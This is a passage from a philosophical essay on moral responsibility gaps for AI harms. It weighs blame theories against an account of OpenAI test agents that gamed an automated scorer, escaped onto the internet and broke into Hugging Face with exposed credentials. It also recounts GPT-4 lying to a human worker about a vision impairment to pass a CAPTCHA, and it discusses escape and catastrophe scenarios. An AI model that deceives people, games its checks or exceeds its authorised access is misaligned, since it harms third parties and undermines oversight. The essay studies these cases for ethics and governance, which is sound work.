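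Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real problem is a control gap. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. An agent has a control gap when its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have, or should imitate if it cannot have it. A drunk driver has a control gap because he exposes others to an unacceptable risk, unlike a careful driver who crashes because the sun was in her eyes. The acceptable level of risk may be lower for machines than for people.

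Enablers have a duty to close control gaps, whether by improving the machine, arranging for people to intervene, adding safety barriers or restricting where it operates. If they fail, they are in principle to blame for that failure even if no harm follows, and indirectly to blame for anything that goes wrong as a result.

This account usefully directs attention to a time when somebody can still act. But Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also claim that when a machine has a control gap, its enablers must have failed in their duty. That is doubtful if a machine can pose an unacceptable risk that nobody could have detected.

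### Harms that nobody could have foreseen

The dog owner's clip had a hidden factory fault, so the harm can't be traced back to a blameworthy choice. Tracing is weakest for harms like this, which no reasonable person could have foreseen.

Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how it is described. Matthias imagines a robot dog that experiments with different ways of walking, learns that galloping saves battery power, and runs into a small child. Its maker could hardly have predicted the galloping, but knew it was selling a machine that changes how it moves to homes with children. The harm was easy to foresee if it is described as a collision with a child, and every harm is foreseeable if it is described as vaguely as "something going wrong".

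To be blamed, developers should have foreseen more than a vague possibility of harm, but they need not have foreseen exactly how it would happen. Nearly all of them would have an excuse if they had to foresee the exact mechanism, since people build learning systems to find solutions that their makers did not think of. But if the vaguest foresight were enough, inventors would be to blame for any harm their inventions caused. Danaher says it would be unfair to call it reckless to build any highly autonomous machine that could cause harm, since people do not treat the makers of other useful devices this way.

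Under a more reasonable standard, a developer is at fault if it should have foreseen the kind of harm and had some practical way to make it less likely. The maker of the robot dog could have limited its speed, which would have protected the child whatever gait the dog learned. Many precautions work like this, so someone can be at fault for omitting one even if they could not have predicted how the harm would come about.

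A developer that chooses not to test a model for dangerous behaviour also cannot plead surprise if reasonable tests would have revealed it. The excuse becomes weaker once a similar accident has happened. After one robot dog has galloped into a child, the makers of other robot dogs should foresee that theirs could do the same.

Some harms would pass even these tests. Suppose the maker limited the dog's speed and tested it thoroughly, but a child was hurt through a combination of faults that no expert had thought of. Under tracing, nobody would be to blame, which seems right. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would agree, but they would add that because the accident was blameless, the risk behind it must have been acceptable, however tragic the outcome. This does not follow, because people can be excused for running a risk they could not have known about, even if none of them would have accepted it.

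### Kiener's abundance of responsibility

People who are not to blame may still owe an explanation. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) uses this idea to argue that AI produces too much responsibility rather than too little. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would disrespect the parents if he told them it was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks he owes them an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and the failure was beyond his control.

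Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. It applies to anyone who caused or contributed to a harm and had a duty to guard against harms of that kind, even if they were not at fault and did not foresee what happened. His argument relies on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason persists when someone fails to act on it. A parent who had reason to take the children to the beach today, and did not, now has reason to take them tomorrow. The lorry driver cannot undo the child's death, so the next best thing includes acknowledging his part in it and answering the parents' questions.

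With AI, many people meet these conditions. Kiener describes a self-driving car whose software, written by Carol, sometimes mistakes a short gap in fog for clear weather and speeds up. The owner, Dan, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well on wet roads. The car skids and crashes, though neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan are both answerable, and in a real case so might be testers, regulators, interface designers and executives. Kiener sees a dilemma, because holding all of them answerable is impractical, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

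This dilemma is less serious than it looks, because an investigator need not choose arbitrarily whom to approach. Kiener himself suggests that people who bear more responsibility may have a stronger obligation to answer, and that it may be appropriate to approach them first.

A more fundamental objection is that someone can be answerable for a harm without being to blame for it, so a gap in blame could remain. Kiener replies that once people reliably answer to each other, it is unclear what else blame is needed for, though he accepts that it may be warranted if an inquiry uncovers fault. Danaher's evidence suggests that many victims would want someone to be punished even if they received an explanation, but Kiener could reasonably say that they are sometimes wrong to want this.

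### Sceptics about the gap

Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* divides responses into doubt that technology creates responsibility gaps, acceptance of the gaps without much concern, and concern about them. Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) falls into the first group. Tigard disagrees with both pessimists, who want to scale back or halt AI, and optimists, who want to bridge the gap, because both assume that a gap exists. He has also discussed responsibility as having three "faces": attribution, accountability and answerability. If responsibility is this varied, showing that one kind is missing does not show that the others are.

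In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon (2025) suggest that much of the debate repeats older disagreements about responsibility, particularly about the significance of reactions such as resentment and gratitude. This would explain why better information about AI has not settled the debate.

Kiener lists the philosopher Peter Königs among those who argue that responsibility gaps are not a problem. The philosophers Simpson and Müller defend a similar view, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss. Bridges occasionally collapse without anyone being at fault, and society accepts this as long as engineers took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller think society should also accept blameless AI failures if the AI reduces the overall risk, minimises the risk to each person, and fails as rarely as is technologically feasible. Danaher later became more relaxed about gaps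 too, arguing in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some are welcome.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has yet settled what counts as reasonable care in designing and using AI, so comparing AI with bridges assumes what is in dispute. This is a good objection to blanket reassurance, but it is weaker where ordinary standards already exist, as they do for computer security.

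### Verdicts on the Hugging Face break-in

None of these positions clears OpenAI of all blame, though Matthias's comes closest. Taken literally, it excuses the staff for the break-in itself, since they could not have predicted how the agents would carry it out. But Matthias was writing about machines that people cannot supervise or cannot afford to supervise, and OpenAI could have supervised its agents with the monitors it already had.

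Sparrow's argument partly depends on the maker and the user being different people. The maker has warned the user of the risk, and the user cannot control what the maker built. OpenAI was both maker and user, so it could not pass the risk on to a customer. Sparrow also makes an exception for negligence, and the missing monitors and the restart on 7 July are good grounds for applying it.

Danaher's standard is harder to meet. Nobody at OpenAI intended the attack. To be reckless, somebody would have had to know of a serious risk and carry on anyway. The leaders who oversaw the repairs may not have known enough to count as reckless. The executives would be more likely to qualify if they did dismiss the warning that the New York Times reported. Unless somebody establishes who knew what, many people will share the blame, each bearing only a little, and people who want to see someone punished will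 be disappointed.

Tracing gives the clearest answer. By 27 June, staff could have foreseen this kind of harm outside the test, though not the particular flaws. They could have made it less likely without knowing about any specific flaw, by running the monitors or stopping the test. Tracing gives a less clear answer about the people who first designed the test, who had seen none of the later warnings but knew they were testing for dangerous hacking ability.

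Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would say that a control gap existed well before the agents reached Hugging Face, by the time they got onto the internet in May at the latest. On this view, people at OpenAI were already failing in their duty and would have been to blame even if the agents had never attacked anyone. If the leaders who restarted the test have an excuse because nobody told them about the message board, blame may shift to those who should have told them. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also treat companies as moral agents, so they can blame OpenAI itself if no individual did anything very wrong.

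The gap in active responsibility fits best of the four, because the responders advised on 27 June that the test could continue. There was also a gap in explanation, because investigators could not find out why so many agents stopped at once on 12 July. Public accountability, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci define it, applies to public bodies, so it is more relevant to the British institute's test than to OpenAI's.

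More parties are answerable for the break-in under Kiener's account than under the others. They include OpenAI's staff and executives, JFrog, whose software contained the flaws, and perhaps the users who left their credentials exposed, though these users may owe Hugging Face only a short explanation and an apology. However, several of the worst failures were omissions, such as not running the monitors and not reporting the message board after seeing it. Kiener ties answerability to causing harm and deliberately leaves aside the difficulties that omissions raise, so his account needs extending to cover this case properly.

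The sceptics can treat the break-in as a familiar kind of corporate failure. Simpson and Müller's bridge collapse is blameless only if the engineers took all reasonable precautions, and OpenAI did not.

### Verdicts on a catastrophe that people had predicted

Now suppose that a developer's system escapes and nobody can ever regain control of it, though many people survive. Researchers had publicly warned about this for years, and some of the developer's own staff had put the chance at several per cent.

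The developer can be to blame without having known that the harm would happen, even if the chance of it was small. Drunk drivers usually get home safely, but one who crashes is still to blame, because he knew that he was running a serious risk. When the harm is this large, a chance of several per cent is also a serious risk.

A better defence is that the warnings were about advanced AI in general, and the developer had no particular reason to suspect this system. Such vague foresight is rarely enough to blame the maker of an ordinary product. But an AI developer may be unable to learn from its first accident, as makers of ordinary products can, because the accident may be irreversible. It therefore seems reasonable to expect the developer to act on less specific warnings.

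Matthias's argument would still imply that nobody is responsible for what the system does after it escapes. But the argument assumes that society cannot do without the machine, so the developer would have to show that society needed a system that many people had warned against. Sparrow's argument would imply that nobody should use a system in the first place if nobody could be responsible for the deaths it might cause. He argued this only for war, but people presumably owe bystanders the same respect that he thinks soldiers owe their enemies.

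Danaher's standard would be easier to meet than in the Hugging Face case, because public warnings make it harder to deny knowing about the risk. His objection to calling all autonomous machines reckless would also be weaker, since it concerned useful devices with ordinary risks. But no punishment of a few managers could be proportionate to the harm, and the pressure to find scapegoats would be enormous. Kiener could hold a large part of the industry answerable, but that would be a poor substitute for preventing the catastrophe.

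The sceptics' position is the hardest to defend here. Tigard could still deny that technology had created a gap, since the warnings would make it fairly clear whom to question. Simpson and Müller have more difficulty. They hold that if robots cannot meet a strict standard of safety, "the best we can do is good enough". That may be tolerable for a machine that replaces a more dangerous human activity, but the lowest feasible risk from a system that could escape permanently may still be far too high, and the developer can choose not to run it. Simpson and Müller's requirement that a technology reduce the overall risk might rule such a system out, but then the protection comes from that requirement, and the comparison with bridges adds little.

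On Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's account, a developer is to blame from the moment it runs a system that poses an unacceptable risk, even if the system never escapes. Regulators who allow it may be to blame too, since they are also enablers. Blame can therefore be assigned before a catastrophe, so it does not depend on anyone surviving one. But somebody has to judge in advance that the risk is unacceptable, and experts disagree widely about how large it is.

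## Does it matter whether the system is narrow or general?

Most of the machines in the philosophers' examples do one job. Matthias's lift carries passengers and Sparrow's aircraft drops bombs. These machines could cause a disaster while doing their jobs, but they couldn't break into another company's servers. OpenAI's agents could, because they ran on models that can write software, search for passwords and reason about how an automated scorer works. This generality seems to excuse a developer in some ways, but in others it makes excuses harder to accept.

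### What makes a system general

A narrow AI system does one task or a small, fixed set of tasks. A general system can pursue many kinds of goals in many settings, including some that its makers did not anticipate. Researchers draw the line between them in different places.

Bengio and colleagues count any AI that can do a variety of tasks as general-purpose. They include even AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, because researchers can adapt such models to related tasks. Other writers give AlphaFold as a standard example of narrow AI.

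Hendrycks, Song and colleagues set a much higher bar in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They adapt tests that psychologists use on people to score ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, mathematics and memory. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% overall and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, but both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so matching it would not make a machine general.

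The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote in 2014 that a generally intelligent system should handle problems "quite different from those anticipated by its creators". *The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) quotes this among several definitions of AGI. It is the most useful of them for assigning responsibility, because it refers to what the makers anticipated. A company that sets out to build such a system wants it to cope with situations nobody has planned for, so the company should expect that it may also act in ways nobody planned.

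The human-level definition is the least useful for assigning responsibility. A model with a poor memory can still break into a company's computer systems, and its developer should not escape blame because the model was less versatile than an educated adult.

### Generality, autonomy and capability

Generality is easy to confuse with autonomy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI leaves out autonomous agency. A system could presumably score 100% on it and only answer questions.

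*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates AI systems on four scales, each from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter to people. Goal complexity is how well a system can break a difficult goal into smaller ones and balance them. Generality is the range of tasks it can do. The paper applies the scales to four systems: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; the chatbot ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later chatbot that could also operate a computer; and Waymo's self-driving car.

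| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The scores are judgements rather than measurements, and the two language models are now old. But they show that a system can score high on one property and low on another. The Waymo car is the most autonomous of the four but less general than ChatGPT-3.5, which needed a person to start every task and check the result. AlphaGo could beat the best human players, so it was extremely capable, but it could affect nothing except a game of Go.

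Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also stress that a system's scores can change even when the underlying model doesn't. Giving the system a web browser or access to other software can raise its efficacy, and adding a memory can let it pursue more complex goals. This matters for dividing blame between developer and deployer. If a developer releases a chatbot and a bank connects it to its payment system, the bank has made it possible for the chatbot's errors to cause wrong payments.

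### What generality changes

A developer can come close to listing the ways a narrow system might fail, but can never complete such a list for a general one. A self-driving car may hit someone in circumstances no engineer imagined, but that is still a driving failure, and the maker can test for collisions, missed signals and blocked roads. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that general-purpose agents may carry risks from one domain into another, or behave unexpectedly when people use them in contexts nobody anticipated.

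Narrow systems also have an intended use, which helps people judge whether they are defective. A lift that strands its passengers is defective because lifts are for moving people between floors. A general model has no single purpose, so it is harder to say whether bad advice about repairing a boat is a defect or a limit of the technology. This difficulty matters less for loss of control, because breaking into a stranger's servers is a failure whatever the system is for, unless somebody with the authority to request it has done so. Developers can also publish what their models should never do, which gives everyone else a standard to apply.

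Generality also affects who sets the goal. AlphaGo's developers decided that it should win at Go, whereas the user of a general agent supplies a goal in a sentence or two and the agent works out the intermediate steps. If the user asks for something dangerous, some of the blame shifts from the developer to the user. But an agent may also adopt an intermediate goal that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did when they set out to fool the scorer. The developer still bears some blame in such a case, because its training may have encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI's training, for example, had accidentally rewarded getting around obstacles.

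Finally, a system with a wide range of skills, unlike a jammed lift, might work out that it cannot finish its task if someone stops it, and it might have the means to interfere. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested GPT-4 for the ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. It found neither ability, but Calderonio describes an episode from the test in which GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The testers nudged it towards hiring a human worker online, who asked whether it was a robot. After a further prompt to reason, GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

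Whether a system can resist being stopped depends at least as much on its autonomy and capability as on its generality. A computer virus, for example, does only one thing but can be hard to remove. If there is a real possibility that a system will resist being stopped, its developer cannot rely on switching it off when something goes wrong, and therefore needs better evidence that it is safe before running it.

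### Why generality can make a developer more blameworthy

A developer who could not have listed every way the system might fail can still be to blame when it causes harm. As with the robot dog, blame and negligence usually require only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not that anyone could have predicted exactly what the system would do.

Published warnings describe many of the relevant kinds of harm. The report by Bengio and colleagues, for instance, has sections on cyberattacks and loss of control. It also warns that testing before release could miss dangerous abilities, partly because models increasingly exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer aware of this knows that passing the tests is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. The maker of a new kind of lift would rarely have so much warning. Generality can therefore make a developer more blameworthy, if the warnings apply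 to systems like the one it is building.

The developer also knows that its list of possible failures is incomplete, so it has reason to take precautions that work even against failures it did not list. Someone who rents out a hall for any event cannot predict what will start a fire, but still has to provide exits. For a general AI system, equivalent precautions include restricting network access, monitoring what the system does and being able to stop every copy quickly.

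Warnings differ in quality, so a developer is not at fault merely because it ignored one. What it should have done depends on the evidence behind the warning, how bad the harm would be and how burdensome the precaution would have been. A small firm that adapts another company's model may reasonably know less than the company that trained it.

### Two ways to lose $460 million

A trading failure in 2012 shows how people assigned responsibility when a very narrow system ran out of control. Knight Capital, a financial firm, used a program called a router to send its customers' orders to the stock market. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2013), Knight had moved part of the router's code in 2005, which broke a function that the firm no longer meant to use but had left in place. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code incorrectly, and when the market opened on 1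 August, some customers' orders triggered the broken function. It could not tell when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders to the market.

In 45 minutes, Knight Capital's router sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212. This left Knight with about $3.5 billion of unwanted holdings in 80 stocks and about $3.15 billion of bets against another 74, according to an SEC order quoted by Courthouse News. Knight lost more than $460 million, nearly bankrupting it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

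Before the market opened that morning, one of Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The SEC also found that Knight had no adequate control to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. It charged the firm but no individuals. Without admitting or denying the findings, Knight paid a $12 million penalty, about 2.6% of its loss, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

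Knight's router was ordinary software with no learned behavior. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) cites a test by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, under which an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own perception and learning. The router had no autonomy by that test. A fast program and a missing check can therefore be enough to cause a temporary loss of control, even if the system is neither general nor autonomous in this sense.

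Suppose another brokerage buys a general agent from an AI developer and asks it to fill the same 212 orders at the best possible price. The agent works out that a rival firm's trades are pushing prices up. It finds a rival employee's password online, logs in and cancels the orders that protect the rival against a fall in the market. Within 45 minutes, the rival has lost $460 million.

The control Knight lacked would not have helped here, since 212 orders went in and 212 came out. The brokerage or the developer could have limited which computers the agent could contact, and that would have worked even if nobody had thought of stolen passwords.

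The victims also differ. Knight bore most of its own loss, which it failed to prevent despite a strong financial incentive. The rival in the imagined case had not agreed to take any risk from the agent. It would also face two companies that could blame each other. The developer could argue that the brokerage gave the agent too much access, and the brokerage could reply that it had no reason to expect a burglary. Knight had no one else to blame because it maintained and ran its own router.

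In both cases, however, the main test of fault is whether someone failed to take a reasonable precaution that they could have taken. The SEC criticised Knight for checking that its existing controls worked instead of asking how the router might malfunction, and for reacting too narrowly to earlier incidents. Investigators could make the same criticisms of the brokerage or the developer. After the break-in at Hugging Face, neither could plausibly claim that it was unforeseeable for an agent to use exposed passwords.

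### Calderonio's start button

Calderonio argues that generality does not change where control lies. GPT-4 told the worker a lie that nobody had instructed it to tell. Calderonio denies that the lie was an action, for which the machine might be responsible, and asks whether the machine would do anything if nobody pressed a start button.

Calderonio imagines a fully automated car factory. A person presses a button, and the robots then build a car without further help and cannot stop until they finish or fail. On a normal day, the factory produces the car in the blueprint, and the person who pressed the button is responsible for it. On another day, a part is missing. The robots make a substitute from other parts, so the finished car differs from the design.

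Calderonio accepts that it may be too much to hold the person entirely responsible for the improvised car, especially if it hurts someone, because the person could neither foresee nor control the change. But the robots did not decide to improvise, because they were carrying out a program that allowed for adaptation. Calderonio argues that the same is true of a universal factory that can make any object on request. Although the factory is general, it makes nothing until someone presses the button and names the object.

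One objection is that outside events trigger human behaviour too. Calderonio replies that a person whose alarm clock rings can stay in bed, whereas the factory cannot refuse to start. If a programmer added a rule that made the factory refuse at random, the refusal would express the programmer's will. Calderonio concedes that Sparrow may be right to compare programmers to the parents of grown children. But the comparison does not fit the people who use an AI system, because the system never stops depending on their input.

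Calderonio concludes that pressing the button is the last relevant human choice. Sparrow's commander can therefore be blamed after all, because he chose to activate an autonomous weapon and could foresee that it might make errors. Calderonio thinks this at least narrows the responsibility gap.

The argument rebuts the claim that no human was involved, but it does not establish fault. Starting a process shows only that a person helped cause what followed. A driver who starts a car with a hidden brake defect helps cause the resulting crash but is not to blame for it. To establish blame, Calderonio has to add that the harm was foreseeable. Knowing that "it might make errors" is not enough, because that is true of every machine and every employee.

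Focusing on who pressed the start button can also direct attention to the wrong person. The SEC's main charges against Knight concerned missing controls, poor testing and inadequate reviews, not who had started the router. At OpenAI, whoever launched the test may have had much less power than the executives who could have required monitoring. Some of the worst failures there came after the launch, such as the advice on 27 June that the test did not need to stop, and an argument about starting a system does not cover them.

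Calderonio's universal factory also gives a reason to think that generality matters. Someone who presses the button in the car factory knows roughly what will come out. Someone who asks a universal factory for "a way to get across town faster" knows much less, so they should take more care before pressing the button. Both people cause the result, but they need different precautions to avoid fault.

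### How the rules draw the line

Rules written for a particular field can cover the narrow systems people use in it. Knight, for example, broke a rule on stock market access that the SEC had adopted in 2010. The general agent in the imagined case started with a trading task but went on to commit a burglary, so a rule written only for trading might not have covered what went wrong. Legislators have responded with rules that apply to general models whatever people use them for.

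The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers of such models have extra duties if the models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations, roughly what the leading models of early 2025 needed. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold based on factors such as their autonomy and the tools they can use. Bengio and colleagues caution that the Act uses "systemic risk" to mean a risk of large-scale harm from these models, whereas their own report uses it for risks that arise from the widespread use of AI across society.

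Similarly, California's Senate Bill 53 covers models trained on broad data and designed for general use, but only if their training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the European threshold, so a model between the two thresholds could face extra duties in Europe but none under the Californian law.

Computing power is a practical threshold because a developer can estimate it before training begins and a regulator can check it without deciding what intelligence is. But it is a poor measure of danger and is becoming worse. Bengio and colleagues write that recent improvements have come increasingly from refining models after their initial training and from letting them use more computing power when they answer. A threshold based on training does not count the computing power used to answer. OpenAI gave some of the agents in its ExploitGym test far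 more computing power than its customers can get, and none of it would have counted towards either threshold.

Distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one, weakens the measure further. Bengio and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reportedly spent only about $10,000 on fine-tuning a model this way, not counting its initial training. A developer can therefore give a model new abilities with far less computing power than the stronger model required.

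Training compute also does not show what a model can access. A model's training compute is the same whether it answers questions in a chat window or controls a company's servers, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would score the two systems very differently. Compute thresholds are therefore better suited to deciding which developers to inspect than to deciding who was at fault. A developer may be careful or careless whether its model is above or below a threshold. But a developer whose model exceeds one knows that legislators consider the model a possible source of large-scale harm, which makes it harder to plead ignorance.

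In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a test based on what a system can do. Aguirre reinterprets the letters of AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Systems with only one or two of these properties are easier to manage, whether they are highly capable but narrow, general but in need of constant supervision, or autonomous but limited in scope. Systems that combine all three are the most dangerous, and Aguirre would impose the strictest liability on their developers. Aguirre would also put hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI.

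This test comes closer than a count of operations to what matters for blame, because it measures how far a system can act without people and how many kinds of thing it can do. It is also harder to apply, because someone has to decide how much autonomy is "high", and a deployer can increase it after the developer has finished. In Aguirre's full version of AGI, all three properties match or exceed the best human abilities. OpenAI's agents worked for days without direction and were good enough at hacking to break into a real company, but they probably fell short of that standard. A rule that applied only to full AGI would have missed them, so systems that combine the three properties at lower levels need rules too. Aguirre proposes tiers of regulation based on risk.

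The test can also underrate the danger of systems that are not general. An AI program that was good only at hacking and at copying itself between computers would be highly autonomous and, within its field, highly intelligent. Aguirre's test would place this program in a less dangerous category than a general agent because it lacked generality, although it might be just as hard to stop.

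## Is it wrong to build a system that may escape control, and who shares the blame?

A developer that runs a system which may escape control puts other people at risk, usually without asking them. If imposing this risk is wrong, it is wrong even when the system never escapes. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares the decision to one made by a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge just as it starts to open. He asks his passengers whether he should jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström thinks the head of an AI company has even more reason for restraint, because far more lives are at stake, nobody has reliable odds, and the people at risk, unlike the passengers, haven't been asked.

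Imposing a risk on people without their consent can't be enough to make an act wrong, since people do this whenever they drive to work or light a stove in a block of flats. Moral theories differ on what else is needed.

### A 1% chance of a million deaths

Suppose a company wants to use a general agent for medical research. The project is certain to save 20,000 lives, and each of the world's 8 billion people has the same chance of being among them. But the agent needs access to the hospital and power networks of a country with 10 million inhabitants, and there is a 1% chance that it will escape and cause a million deaths there. The company has not asked the inhabitants.

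Expected-value reasoning multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A 1% chance of a million deaths counts as 10,000 deaths. The project saves twice that number, so by this reasoning the company should go ahead.

This calculation ignores how widely the possible outcomes vary. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares a coin toss that pays 10 or costs 1 with another that pays 1,000,010 or costs 1,000,001. Both have an expected value of 4.5, but nearly everyone would treat them as very different bets. A gambler can decide how much risk to take with his own money, but the company is risking other people's lives. A defender of expected value could reply that caution also risks other people's lives, since 20,000 people die if the company holds back.

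Rights-based ethics starts from what one person may do to another. A surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor and use his organs to save two patients, even though this would save more lives than it took. This idea is hard to extend to risk, because if people had a right against every risk of death, nobody could drive. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson answers that people may expose someone to a risk if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Pedestrians face some danger from cars, but nearly all of them gain from having roads. The exchange is much worse for the inhabitants of the small country, who get a 1-in-400,000 chance of rescue for a 1-in-1,000 chance of death. On this view, the company may not go ahead unless they agree.

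Contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon think an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allows it. They compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up, so small benefits to many people cannot outweigh a grave loss to one. But they disagree about whether to compare people's prospects before the act or their fates after it.

If they compare prospects, the project should not go ahead, because each inhabitant's 1-in-1,000 chance of death is 400 times larger than the chance of rescue that anyone loses if the company holds back. If they compare fates, the patients may have the stronger complaint, because some of them will certainly die without the project, whereas there is only a 1% chance that an escape kills anybody. A contractualist who discounts the victims' complaints by that chance would let the company proceed. Troublingly, the answer would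 be the same if an escape killed all 8 billion people, because contractualists do not add different people's complaints together.

The other views agree about that extreme case. The expected death toll rises to 80 million, and everyone on Earth faces a 1-in-100 chance of death in exchange for a 1-in-400,000 chance of being saved. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström doesn't treat that figure as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions. But he thinks developers should have to show the risk is small before releasing a system.

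How small the risk must be is a matter of judgement. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in exchange for advanced AI, and put his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

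In the taxi example, consent would settle the matter. But if each of 8 billion people had a veto, almost no large project could go ahead. Häggström accepts this and asks instead for democratic consent from a well-informed public, which no AI company has obtained.

### Surgery on everyone

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, best known for warning about AI, makes a numerical case for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) despite the risk. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

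Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any x below about 97%.

That limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would fall to one in three. Delay is also an option. On Bostrom's figures, each person has roughly a 1-in-40 chance of dying during a year's delay, before the benefits arrive, so waiting a year is worthwhile if it would cut a 20% risk of catastrophe to below about 18%. In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best choice is often to delay, typically by a few years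 at most. He favours moving quickly to the point where the technology works and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

A heart patient chooses to have surgery, whereas an AI company would impose a risk on people who have not agreed to it. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom also counts only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. These are good reasons not to treat his calculation as permission to take the risk. An average gain does not entitle anyone to impose a gamble on others, particularly one that most people would expect to lose. But Bostrom does show that refusing to build the technology could mean giving up large benefits, which critics of AI companies sometimes ignore.

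### Recklessness, negligence and luck

A person who knows of a serious, unjustified risk and runs it anyway is reckless. A negligent person fails to notice or guard against a risk that a reasonable person would have dealt with. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend for the thrill of it is reckless, and one who forgets to check the mirror is negligent. (Negligence as a legal claim has further requirements.)

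The leaders of AI companies can hardly say that loss of control never occurred to them. Häggström notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and that Amodei once put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25%. If they are at fault, it is for something closer to recklessness than to negligence. Whether they are reckless depends on whether the risk is serious and whether anything justifies taking it.

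Some scholars doubt the first of these. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They would rather people studied how companies and institutions actually use AI. Their search ended in September 2024, so it missed the incidents of 2026, and a weak paper about a danger does not show that the danger is small. A company could still reasonably reject some of these warnings, but it is harder to justify doing so when its own leaders are issuing them.

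Luck makes blame harder to assign. Suppose two companies run equally careless tests, but only one company's agents escape and harm someone. Most people would blame that company more, although neither company controlled the difference. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel called this moral luck. A sensible response is to blame both companies equally for their carelessness, but to hold that only the one that caused harm owes the victim an explanation and compensation.

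Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that luck was partly why Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. Amodei (2026) came close to agreeing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he wrote that every leading AI company should act as if the attack had happened to it.

### The developers' defence

Developers have a better defence than ignorance if they can show that the risk is justified, and part of that case rests on AI's benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people will die in each year of delay who could have been saved.

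The defence also holds that developers can change the risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of the dice. On this view, whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well they can inspect it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. The important question is therefore who builds AI and how.

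The argument from replacement is that if a careful company stops, less careful rivals or authoritarian governments will build the same systems anyway. Stopping would then keep the company from taking part in the harm but leave everyone in more danger. Someone who cares about the victims should therefore stay in the race and try to win it.

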